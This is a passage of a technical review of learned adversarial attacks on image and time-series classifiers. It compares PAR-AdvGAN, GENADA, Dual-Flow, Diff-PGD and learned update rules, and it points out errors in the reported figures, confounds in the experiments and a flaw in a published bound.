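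The last row of the table suggests that such small differences may not mean much. It has the same source model, eps and λ as the main experiment, but its perturbation rates were 8.95, 10.88 and 11.40, compared with 8.29, 9.27 and 9.95 in the main experiment. Different numbers of passes could explain the two higher rates, but not 8.95, which falls between the main generator's rates after one pass and after two. The two experiments therefore probably used separately trained generators or differed in some setting that the preprint omits. Distortion differed by at least 0.66 between these two experiments with the same listed settings, while the largest difference between values of λ was 0.45. Several training runs for each value would be needed to show that λ has an effect.

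### Errors in the reported figures

Some of the preprint's figures are almost certainly copying errors, and two of these affect the comparison with AdvGAN.

For Inception-ResNet-v2, the preprint lists perturbation rates of 10.6939, 11.6411 and 12.5852 for both AdvGAN and FGSM. These values plainly belong to FGSM, whose rate depends almost entirely on its limit. FGSM's rate was 10.6936 on Inception-v3 with a limit of 11, and 11.6408 and 12.5848 on Inception-v4 with limits of 12 and 13. AdvGAN, with eps settings of 12, 18 and 28, would hardly reproduce FGSM's rates by chance.

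AdvGAN's true distortion on Inception-ResNet-v2 is therefore unknown, so the comparison has to exclude its strongest result, a success rate of 73.7% at its third setting, compared with 57.2% for PAR-AdvGAN. AdvGAN's eps value of 28 would allow much larger changes than PAR-AdvGAN's 20, so it may have succeeded more often because it distorted the images far more, but it may also have been more effective at similar distortion.

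The second duplication is in the results for ViT-B/16. At the first setting, AdvGAN and DI-FGSM have the same perturbation rate, 10.59, and the same success rate on each of the eight targets. AdvGAN's figures are more likely to be the wrong ones, because DI-FGSM's success rates change gradually from the first setting to the second, while AdvGAN's jump from 61.2% to 74.9% on one defended classifier and drop from 70.3% to 60.5% on Inception-v4. Zhang and colleagues report that PAR-AdvGAN beats AdvGAN by an average of 6.85 points on ViT-B/16, which includes the doubtful setting. PAR-AdvGAN still leads at the other two settings, by 9.9 and 4.2 points.

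The remaining errors matter less, and none affects PAR-AdvGAN's own perturbation rates or success rates. The preprint gives the average advantage over AdvGAN on ResNet-50 as 25.37 points, but that is the advantage at the first setting. The average over all three is 33.3. One of BIM's success rates with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source appears as 40.7%, but the printed mean is correct only if that rate was 50.7%. These errors suggest that nobody checked the tables closely against the original output, which someone could do with the released code and models.

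### Experiments that would isolate the cause

The following runs would show what the parts of PAR-AdvGAN's design contribute. Each run records the perturbation rate and attack success after every pass. The first is the simplest and most useful.

| Run | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN, repeated, clipped only to the pixel range | how fast the perturbation grows without a distance limit |
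| AdvGAN, repeated, with projection around x₀ | how much a hard limit achieves without new training |
| PAR-AdvGAN without the loss on distance from x₀ | whether that loss reduces growth |
| PAR-AdvGAN without the loss on step size | whether later steps become larger |
| PAR-AdvGAN without x₀ as an input | whether the generator uses the original to correct itself |

The second run would be the hardest test for PAR-AdvGAN. If repeated AdvGAN with projection matched PAR-AdvGAN's success at the same average distortion, the second input and the extra losses would be unnecessary for containing the perturbation. A tie in overall success is unlikely because PAR-AdvGAN already has a large lead after a single pass. A fair test would therefore compare how much each generator gains from its second and third passes.

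## Experiments on time series: one step against many under the same budget

PAR-AdvGAN's success and distortion rose together, so its results do not show how much of the improvement came from additional passes and how much from larger changes. GENADA, an attack on time series that Baronov and colleagues published in August 2026, allows a closer comparison because its one-step and iterated versions both work under a fixed limit on the total change. Iterating raised the share of series that fooled the classifier in four of the nine published comparisons and lowered it in five.

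### How the two versions train

Both versions train a generator against a classifier whose weights stay frozen. The one-step version changes each value in the clean series once, by at most ε. The iterated version, iGENADA, takes T steps of at most ε/T each and feeds the altered series back to the generator between steps. GENADA's generator receives only the current series, whereas the generator of Zhang and colleagues also receives the clean input.

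During training, the tanh function bounds each step. The sign function would also bound it, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so no gradient would reach the generator's weights. After training, an attacker no longer needs gradients and can switch to sign, which changes every value by the full amount allowed. If the classifier is close to linear within the budget, this is also the most damaging choice, for the same reason that FGSM works.

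iGENADA starts training with three steps and adds one per epoch until it reaches T, which was mainly 5 or 15. Gradients flow back only through the last three steps (k = 3). With T = 15, the attack reaches its full length in the 13th epoch, out of a maximum of 200.

Similar schedules exist for learned optimizers, which are neural networks that update the weights of other networks over many steps. *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize* (2020) gradually lengthens the training runs so that the optimizer can learn simple short-run patterns first. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also includes such a schedule and notes that gradients through long chains of steps are noisy because they can explode or vanish. Stopping the gradient after three steps avoids much of that problem.

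But it also means that iGENADA soon stops training directly on clean series. In the first epoch, gradients reach all three steps, including the one that starts from x₀. The second epoch has four steps, and gradients reach only the last three, which start from x₁, x₂ and x₃. By the end of a run with T = 15, gradients reach only the steps that start from x₁₂, x₁₃ and x₁₄. The generator's response to x₀ still changes, because every step uses the same weights, but training no longer corrects it directly.

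### Fooling rates in nine comparisons

Baronov and colleagues used three datasets with two classes each. PowerCons contains household electricity readings, and GunPoint contains the hand movements of actors who either draw a gun or just point. Strawberry comes from a collection of 983 infrared spectra of fruit purees at the Quadram Institute, and the task is to tell authentic strawberry from adulterated or other purees. The test sets have 180, 150 and 370 series respectively.

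The target classifiers were an LSTM, which reads a series one value at a time, a convolutional network called ResCNN, and PatchTST, a transformer that divides a series into short segments. The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4. According to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), the archive's older series, including GunPoint and Strawberry, are already scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A budget of 0.3 therefore lets an attack move every reading by 0.3 standard deviations, which produces a perturbation with 30% of the series' L₂ norm.

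The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test series whose predicted label changes. Iterated FGSM, also called BIM, took ten steps.

| Dataset | Target | GENADA, one step | GENADA, iterated | Change in points | FGSM, one step | FGSM, iterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 18.5% | 67.4% | +48.9 | 36.1% | 11.3% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 66.1% | 57.2% | −8.9 | 38.2% | 67.4% |
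| PowerCons | ResCNN | 45.6% | 74.4% | +28.8 | 38.2% | 88.7% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 71.3% | 77.3% | +6.0 | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 77.3% | 90.7% | +13.4 | 87.6% | 96.9% |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 87.3% | 77.3% | −10.0 | 6.4% | 98.9% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 78.9% | 75.7% | −3.2 | 82.4% | 87.3% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 95.1% | 90.0% | −5.1 | 62.9% | 89.3% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 97.3% | 53.0% | −44.3 | 22.7% | 96.9% |

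Iterating raised GENADA's mean fooling rate from 70.8% to 73.7%, but that gain came entirely from the LSTM trained on PowerCons. Over the other eight comparisons, iterating lowered the rate by an average of 2.9 points. Iterating FGSM raised its fooling rate by an average of 32.3 points, with improvements in eight of the nine comparisons.

An earlier and much broader study also shows that iteration helps gradient attacks on time series. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked one type of classifier on 85 datasets with a budget of 0.1. FGSM reduced its accuracy by an average of 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

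GENADA tended to gain from iteration where its one-step version was weak. The iterated version did worse in all four cases where one step fooled the classifier more than 78% of the time, and better in four of the other five. Perhaps a strong one-step attack leaves little room for improvement. However, unstable training would produce the same pattern even if iteration had no effect, because when a one-step run was unusually good or bad, the iterated run would tend to be closer to average.

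### How reliable the comparison is

Some of the changes are small and could easily be chance. The 6.0-point gain for the LSTM on GunPoint is nine series out of 150, and the 3.2-point loss for the LSTM on Strawberry is 12 out of 370. Dau and colleagues describe two implementations of the same deterministic classifier that differed by up to 6% on some datasets because one used data rounded to six decimal places and the other to eight. The losses and gains of more than 25 points are too large for this kind of sampling error, but they could reflect differences between training runs.

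The two fooling rates behind the largest gain, 18.5% and 67.4%, don't match whole numbers of the 180 test series. For example, 33 series would be 18.3%, and 34 would be 18.9%. The other 16 GENADA rates in the table all match whole numbers of test series. Baronov and colleagues may have averaged the two mismatched rates over batches or repeated runs, or measured them on a different set of series. Twelve of the 18 rates for FGSM and its iterated version don't match either, so comparisons between GENADA and the gradient attacks are probably less exact than the three decimal places in the original suggest.

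Each GENADA rate is also the best result over several generators. Baronov and colleagues tried five architectures, and the best one for the one-step attack may not be the best for the iterated attack. The iterated version has an extra setting, T, so its best result may have been chosen from more attempts. The budgets and training settings could also differ between the two versions in any row. A cleaner experiment would fix the architecture and the budget, train each version several times, and report the average.

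Three datasets are a small sample from an archive of 128. To show how misleading a selection can be, Dau and colleagues tested a deliberately bad idea: throwing away the first quarter of every series before classifying it. They found 20 datasets on which this reduced the error rate. Over all 85 datasets then in the archive, it clearly helped on 19 and made no real difference or did harm on 66. Baronov and colleagues chose their datasets to cover different applications, and nothing suggests that they picked favourable ones, but the results on another three could well have split differently.

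All the tasks have only two classes, which makes the fooling rate harder to interpret. If the classes are equally common, an attack that pushes every series towards the same label can reach about 50% without adapting to each one. With more classes, later steps might be more useful because the generator could target several wrong labels.

Because the total change cannot exceed ε, the experiments can't show whether perturbations would keep growing over repeated steps. Testing this would require running the same generator without the budget, which Baronov and colleagues don't report doing. The budget also doesn't guarantee that the attack is hard to notice. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) point out that people or a simple detector can easily spot formally small changes to a time series. Baronov and colleagues found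 visible high-frequency artefacts in many of the gradient attacks, and sometimes in GENADA's.

Even with these weaknesses, the results suggest that adding steps of a learned generator does not help in itself. If it did, the iterated version should have won most of the comparisons, as iterated FGSM did. PAR-AdvGAN improved with every additional pass on images, but its total distortion could rise each time. This contrast is consistent with much of PAR-AdvGAN's gain coming from larger changes. It is not a direct test, because Zhang and colleagues ran the same generator for one, two and three passes, whereas Baronov and colleagues trained separate generators for the one-step and iterated versions.

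### Why extra steps might not help

None of the following explanations has a direct test in the GENADA experiments.

The two versions have the same budget but probably distort the input by different amounts. With the sign function, the one-step attack moves every value by exactly ε, the maximum allowed, while the iterated attack moves a value by less when its steps have different signs. If the signs were random, the average size of the change would be 0.375ε after five steps and about 0.21ε after 15.

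Disagreement is plausible because a later step may push the series back towards its original class, as can happen with a repeated untargeted AdvGAN. iGENADA trains on its own outputs, which should teach it to avoid this, but perhaps not reliably.

Cancellation can't be the full explanation, since iterated FGSM can also reverse its steps and usually gained from iterating. An attacker could test how much cancellation matters by enlarging the total change to each value to ε after the last step, in the same direction. If iGENADA then matched the one-step version on Strawberry, cancelled steps would be the likely cause of its losses there.

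An iterated generator can be harder to train because its steps have to work well together, but gradients through only the last three steps provide no information about how an early step affects the final result. Research on learned optimizers suggests that this can seriously harm training. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes an experiment that used gradients through short windows of steps to tune the learning rate of Adam, a standard training algorithm. The rate started close to its best value, but tuning lowered it and made the results worse. The sum of the short-window gradients was anti-correlated with the true gradient, so following it tended to move the rate in the wrong direction. That experiment used many windows along each run, while GENADA uses only one at the end, so the bias may take a different form.

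The switch from tanh to sign could also hurt the iterated version more than the single-step one. If the generator outputs 0.5 for a value in the series, tanh moves that value by 46% of the maximum step in training, while sign moves it by the full step in the attack. In a single step, this only makes the perturbation larger. Over several steps, the altered series becomes the next input, so the generator receives series that differ from those it trained on. The mismatch is largest for outputs close to zero, which hardly change the series in training but move it by a full step in the attack.

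Iterated FGSM recomputes the classifier's gradient after every step, so it can adjust when the classifier behaves differently at the new point. GENADA's generator does not use the classifier during an attack. Each input after x₀, starting with x₀ + (ε/T) · sign(G(x₀)), depends only on x₀ and the generator's weights. Extra steps therefore give the generator more computation but no new information about the classifier. A large enough one-step network could learn to output the same final perturbation.

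Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide some indirect support in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 together with an attacking network, so that the classifiers would learn to resist its attacks. When the attacking network received only the image, the resulting classifier had an accuracy of 0.01% under a 20-step PGD attack. When the network also received the classifier's gradient, accuracy under the same attack was 51.17%. Training with a network that took two steps, with a new gradient after the first, raised accuracy to 54.32%.

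The two-step network was also stronger relative to PGD. A 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy 2.0 points more than the one-step gradient network did, but only 0.6 points more than the two-step network did. A second learned step can therefore help when it comes with a fresh gradient. But Jiang and colleagues did not test two steps without gradients, and each network attacked a different classifier, so they did not isolate the effect of the gradient on the second step.

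Baronov and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds how far a generator's output falls short of the best possible perturbation, δ*. It assumes that the generator can match δ* to within η for every input, and that the gradient of the attacker's objective changes by at most M times the change in the perturbation. The average shortfall is then at most Mη²/2, plus a term that vanishes as training converges. The theorem doesn't require more than one step.

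However, the proof mistakenly derives an upper limit on the generator's score where it needs a lower one. Suppose the objective is δ and the budget is 1. The best perturbation is then 1, and a generator that outputs 0.9 falls short by 0.1. But the gradient of this objective is constant, so M is 0, and this part of the bound would allow no shortfall. A corrected bound needs an extra term, η times the size of the gradient at δ*. The shortfall still disappears as η approaches zero, so one step can be enough in principle. The theorem assumes that a real generator gets close to δ* but does not prove it.

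### The distilled version

Baronov and colleagues also trained generators to imitate another attack, such as iterated FGSM. They ran this "teacher" attack once on every training series and stored its perturbations. The generator then learned to reproduce them over one or more steps, without further access to the classifier. This version keeps tanh during the attack because the teacher's changes are often smaller than ε, and a single step with sign could produce only −ε or ε.

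Its loss is the squared distance between the generator's total perturbation and the teacher's, plus an amplitude penalty of α times the squared L₂ norm of the generator's total perturbation. Like PAR-AdvGAN's loss L_d, the penalty measures distance from the clean input, but it is squared and applies only after the last step. A generator flexible enough to minimise the loss for each series would output the teacher's perturbation divided by 1 + α. With α = 0.25, a change of 0.3 would shrink to 0.24.

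On Strawberry, the largest dataset, the best distilled generators nearly matched their teacher's fooling rate. Weaker generators did much worse on GunPoint, which has only 50 training series. One generator architecture beat the teacher, iterated FGSM, on two of the Strawberry classifiers. Baronov and colleagues describe the teacher's rate as a ceiling for a perfect imitator, so this generator's imitation must have been imperfect in a way that happened to help.

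## Evidence from other attacks that use a learned network over several steps

A few other attacks also apply a learned network several times to the same input. Most of them project the image back to a region around x₀ after every step, which prevents perturbation escalation but also hides how far the image would otherwise have drifted. Dual-Flow is more informative because it clips its images only once, after the last step, and Chen and colleagues tested them with and without the clip. Removing the clip raised the average transfer success rate from 71–74% to about 94%, but the unclipped images had started to resemble the target class.

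### Learned update rules

A learned update rule works like PGD, except that a network computes each step. The two examples below come from research on defending a classifier by training it and an attacking network against each other.

Jiang and colleagues give their network the current image together with the classifier's gradient at that image. The last layer applies tanh and multiplies the result by ε, so one step can change a value by at most 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. In the two-step version, each step can use the whole budget, so the two could add up to 0.062, and projection around x₀ then brings the total back to 0.031. (The printed projection formula has a maximum where it needs a minimum, which would enlarge small changes to ε instead of cutting back large ones. This is almost certainly a misprint.)

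On the second step, the network doesn't receive the clean image x₀ separately, and only the projection uses it. Like AdvGAN's generator, the network therefore has no direct measure of how far the image has moved.

Jiang and colleagues kept the attack short because training has to pass gradients back through every step. An epoch took 618 seconds with the one-step network and 805 seconds with the two-step network. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the second step also raised the resulting classifier's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 28.67% to 31.03%. Their main results include no run of more than two steps, so they don't show how the network behaves when it runs for more steps than it was trained on.

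Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, did run their rule for longer. They use a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (a short list of numbers) from one step to the next. It processes each pixel value separately. If gₜ is the classifier's gradient for that value and hₜ is the hidden state, the update is

step = tanh(V hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(U gₜ + W hₜ)

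The learned weights V, U and W contain only 120 numbers. The network never receives the image. Its hidden state acts as a memory of past gradients, like the running total in a momentum attack. As printed, the formula allows a step of almost 1 on the 0–1 scale, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. The attack therefore depends on projection around x₀, which it applies after every step.

Recurrent networks normally have bias terms, which are constants added before the tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed them because they could push an image away from the best perturbation after the attack had found it. The gradient there is close to zero, so the step should be too, but an output bias b would still move a pixel value by tanh(b). With b = 0.01, forty such steps would move the value by 0.4, almost 13 times the budget, if nothing projected it back. Xiong and Hsieh doubted that training over a few steps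 would teach the network to set the biases to zero.

AdvGAN's generator probably has a similar problem when it runs on an image that already fools the classifier. Removing the biases makes a zero step possible but does not guarantee one, because the hidden state may still reflect earlier gradients.

Xiong and Hsieh trained the rule over ten steps, then ran it for 40 against six CIFAR-10 classifiers. The extra 30 steps lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.11 to 0.40 percentage points. The accuracy of a classifier trained on PGD examples fell from 41.07% to 40.70%. Xiong and Hsieh exaggerate when they call the 40-step examples "much stronger". But the rule still worked beyond the ten steps it was trained over, and 40 steps of it lowered accuracy at least as much as 100 steps of PGD on all six classifiers.

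A fresh gradient at each step, the projection and the missing biases could all have helped keep the longer runs stable. Xiong and Hsieh did not remove them one at a time. They report accuracy but not distance, so their results don't show whether the extra steps were small or whether the projection was cancelling large ones.

Network size does not seem to have mattered much. Xiong and Hsieh also tested the attacker from L2LDA, an earlier method that uses a convolutional network with 500,944 parameters. Over ten steps, this attacker was weaker than PGD and the 120-parameter rule was stronger than PGD against all six classifiers.

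### A denoising network inside PGD

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. A program can edit a photograph with one by adding a little random noise and then running the network several times, removing some of the noise each time. The result looks much like the photograph, but the network replaces some of the fine detail and tends to remove unnatural patterns along with the noise.

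Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, put this procedure inside PGD and call the attack Diff-PGD. Each iteration has four stages:

1. Add noise to the current image xₜ and denoise it.
2. Give the denoised copy to the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Trace the gradient back through the denoising to xₜ, and take a PGD step from xₜ.
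4. Project the result onto the L∞ region around x₀.

The attack then discards the denoised copy and starts the next iteration from the projected image. The denoiser runs on its own output within an iteration, usually two or three times, but its changes do not carry over to the next iteration. It influences the direction of the step without adding a perturbation of its own, so Diff-PGD provides little evidence about whether a generator's perturbations accumulate.

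Diff-PGD produces two final images. The first is the projected image, which is within ε of x₀. The second is a denoised copy, which looks more natural but isn't guaranteed to be within ε of x₀, because the denoising comes after the last projection. With a limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that the denoising changes by 5 could end up 21 from its clean value. Xue and colleagues claim the bound only for the projected image.

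Xue and colleagues tested classifiers protected by purification, a defence that denoises every image before classifying it. The attacks used a ResNet-50 classifier as their source model.

| Classifier, with purification | PGD | Diff-PGD, projected | Diff-PGD, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 88% | 72% |
| ResNet-101 | 18% | 38% | 36% |
| ResNet-18 | 26% | 36% | 37% |
| WRN-50 | 20% | 32% | 36% |
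| WRN-101 | 17% | 28% | 36% |

PGD and the projected images had the same L∞ limit of 16/255, so the comparison between them is fair in that respect. The denoised images did clearly better than the projected ones on the last two classifiers, but they may also have been further from x₀.

The evidence on image quality has the same weakness. Xue and colleagues showed 87 people ten sets of three images (a clean one, one from PGD and one from Diff-PGD) and asked which looked realistic. People chose the Diff-PGD images more often than the PGD ones. If the Diff-PGD images were the denoised versions, they may have looked better despite a larger change, or the two attacks may have used different amounts of distortion.

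Tightening the limit had little effect on success against the classifier under attack. With a faster version of Diff-PGD and ten iterations, success fell from 99.6% to 98.8% when the limit dropped from 16/255 to 8/255. With 15 iterations, it was 100% at both limits. Success rates this close to 100% can barely rise, so transfer to other classifiers would be a better test of whether a larger limit helps.

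Xue and colleagues removed the limit for physical attacks, in which they printed an altered picture and stuck it to an object. They show photographs of successful attacks but do not compare the same attack with and without a limit.

### Dual-Flow with and without its clip

Dual-Flow is more like a repeated generator because it needs no classifier gradients during an attack and its networks work on their own previous output. Both networks output how fast and in what direction an image should change. The pretrained network moves the photograph six short steps towards noise, and a fine-tuned copy, which also receives a text description of the target class, moves it six steps back.

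If the fine-tuned copy behaved exactly like the original network, the steps back would roughly undo the steps out and restore the photograph. The total distortion therefore comes from the differences between the two networks, added up over the path. If the fine-tuned network shifts a pixel by an extra 0.02 in the same direction at each step, the pixel ends up 0.12 from its clean value, nearly twice the attack's L∞ limit of 16/255 (about 0.063).

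The table shows how often the attacks made classifiers choose the target class. The transfer averages cover six classifiers other than the source model. The unclipped averages are calculated from the published rates for each classifier.

| Source model | Test | Clipped to 16/255 | Unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Source model itself | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| | Transfer, average | 74.0% | 94.3% |
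| ResNet-152 | Source model itself | 92.4% | 99.2% |
| | Transfer, average | 70.8% | 94.7% |

The clip lowers the success rate by 7 to 9 points against the source model and by 20 to 24 points in transfer. But the success rates with and without the clip are not really comparable. In the examples that Chen and colleagues show, an unclipped image keeps the layout and colours of the photograph but takes on the appearance of the target class, so a classifier that gives it the target label may be right. Such an image is also not really an adversarial example, because people can tell it from the original.

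Even the clipped change contains a faint picture of the target. When Chen and colleagues gave classifiers only this change, stretched to the full pixel range, the six transfer models chose the target class 72% to 73% of the time on average. They show the difference in image quality with pictures but don't report a measured distance for the unclipped images.

The image drifts beyond the limit partly because of how the network was trained. At each step back, training predicts the final image, clips it to within 16/255 of the photograph and computes the classifier's loss on the clipped version. A pixel predicted to finish beyond the limit contributes no gradient, so training doesn't pull it back. The network therefore learns to make the clipped image effective, and the loss doesn't penalize how far the image moves before clipping.

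Chen and colleagues also tried an L₂ penalty that keeps the fine-tuned path close to the original one. Average transfer success was 56.1% with the penalty, compared with 70.8% for the usual method, and success against the source model fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. As with the plain L₂ penalty in AdvGAN's tests, this is probably because the penalty discourages even small departures, while the clip allows any departure within the budget. However, Chen and colleagues don't give the penalty's weight, and a smaller weight might have reduced success less. PAR-AdvGAN relies on penalties of this kind, so they may lower its success too.

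Dual-Flow also outperformed CGNC, an earlier generator, under the same L∞ limit. For attacks transferred from Inception-v3, Dual-Flow's average success rate was 74.0% and CGNC's was 52.8%. From ResNet-152, the rates were 70.8% and 58.4%. Dual-Flow builds on Stable Diffusion, a powerful pretrained image generator, so its advantage may not come from the extra steps.

The experiment on the number of steps is more relevant to repeated application. Transfer success rose steadily as Chen and colleagues increased the number of steps on the way back. But with the version trained on photographs with random noise added, success fell quickly as the number of steps increased. At its usual settings, that version's transfer success was only 15% to 33%, depending on the sampling method.

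Both versions used a learned network repeatedly, but only the successful one had trained on images produced by its own earlier steps. This is fairly good evidence for the second PAR-AdvGAN proposition, that a generator needs such images in training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of running a generator for longer, because extra steps in Dual-Flow appear to divide a path of the same length into smaller parts, while each extra pass of AdvGAN adds another full perturbation.

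### Limits and steps in attacks that query the classifier

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports separate tests of the limit and the number of steps. The attack uses a diffusion model and repeatedly queries the classifier to guide its search. Its limit applies to the latent code, a compressed representation of the image, not the pixels. The figures below are the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

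| Setting | Change in setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latent limit | 0.02 to 0.1 | 78.9% to 22.4% |
| Number of steps | 1 to 9 | 45.8% to 18.3% |
| Queries per step | 30 to 240 | 53.9% to 7.4% |

Raising the limit above 0.1 brought no further gain. Using more queries per step lowered accuracy well below 22.4%, so the main constraint by then was probably the search rather than the distance allowed.

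More steps helped, but they also required more queries. Taking nine times as many steps lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27.5 points, while making eight times as many queries per step lowered it by 46.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests started from different accuracies, but it suggests that much of the benefit of extra steps came from learning more about the classifier, which a plain generator cannot do.

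The attack seems to have succeeded with little loss of image quality. Raising the latent limit from 0.02 to 0.1 increased the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower values mean a closer match, from 57.7 to 59.9, and FID stayed between 57.7 and 60.8 in all the tests. But FID does not measure total distortion, because it compares the overall statistics of two sets of images rather than each altered image with its own original. If an attack turned every cat into a realistic dog and every dog into a realistic cat, FID might hardly change.

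*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) controls distortion by stopping early. It trains an agent by trial and error to alter square patches of an image. The agent receives estimates of how adding or removing distortion in each patch would affect the probability of the correct label. The attack makes small changes, which help limit the total distortion, and stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the agent runs out of steps.

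If an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, success on the third step limits the distortion to three steps' worth, even if a hundred steps were allowed. Repeated AdvGAN attacks could use the same rule if the attacker could check the classifier's prediction after every pass. This would prevent unnecessary changes to images that already fool the classifier, but hard images could still end up far from the originals. The rule is less suitable for transfer attacks, because the attacker cannot check the target's prediction, and an image that fools the source model may not fool the target.

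Some newer attacks avoid the buildup of perturbations by using a single step. For example, *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a flow model, as Dual-Flow does, but generates the altered image in one step.

### How the designs compare

The table compares the designs that have published results for several steps and a limit tied to the clean input.

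| Design | Input to each step | Limit | Reference point | Measured trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step network of Jiang and colleagues | Current image and classifier gradient | tanh on each step, then projection | Clean image | Adding the second step raised the trained classifier's accuracy under PGD by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 |
| Recurrent rule of Xiong and Hsieh | Classifier gradient and hidden state | Projection after every step | Clean image | 40 steps instead of 10 lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points |
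| Diff-PGD, from Xue and colleagues | Current image and a gradient traced through the denoiser | Projection after every step, but not after the optional final denoising | Clean image | Halving the limit cost 0.8 points of success at ten steps |
| Dual-Flow, from Chen and colleagues | Current image, position on the path and target class | One clip after the last step | Clean image | The clip cost 20 to 24 points of transfer success |
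| PAR-AdvGAN, from Zhang and colleagues | Current image and clean image | Penalties on step size and total distance, possibly with a hard limit | Clean image for the distance penalty | Three passes instead of one added 10% to 21% to distortion and 5 to 17 points to transfer success |
| Iterated GENADA, from Baronov and colleagues | Current series | Steps of ε/T | Clean series, where the attack starts | Iterating helped in four of nine comparisons under a fixed budget |

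Every design in the table limits distance from the clean input, but the first three are weak evidence of how a plain generator would behave without that limit. The networks of Jiang and colleagues and of Xiong and Hsieh receive a new gradient at each step, so they can respond when the classifier's behaviour changes. In Diff-PGD, the gradient step changes the input, and the network only helps to choose the direction of the change.

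Dual-Flow comes closer to repeating a plain generator, but it may drift less than AdvGAN would because its steps back retrace a path that would otherwise return roughly to the photograph. It could also drift more, because it targets a particular class and movement beyond the limit doesn't affect its training. Clipping greatly weakened the attack, which shows that much of its effect depended on changes beyond 16/255. It doesn't show how the distance grew over the six steps back. Chen and colleagues could measure that growth by recording the distance between the photograph and the predicted final image at each step, before clipping.
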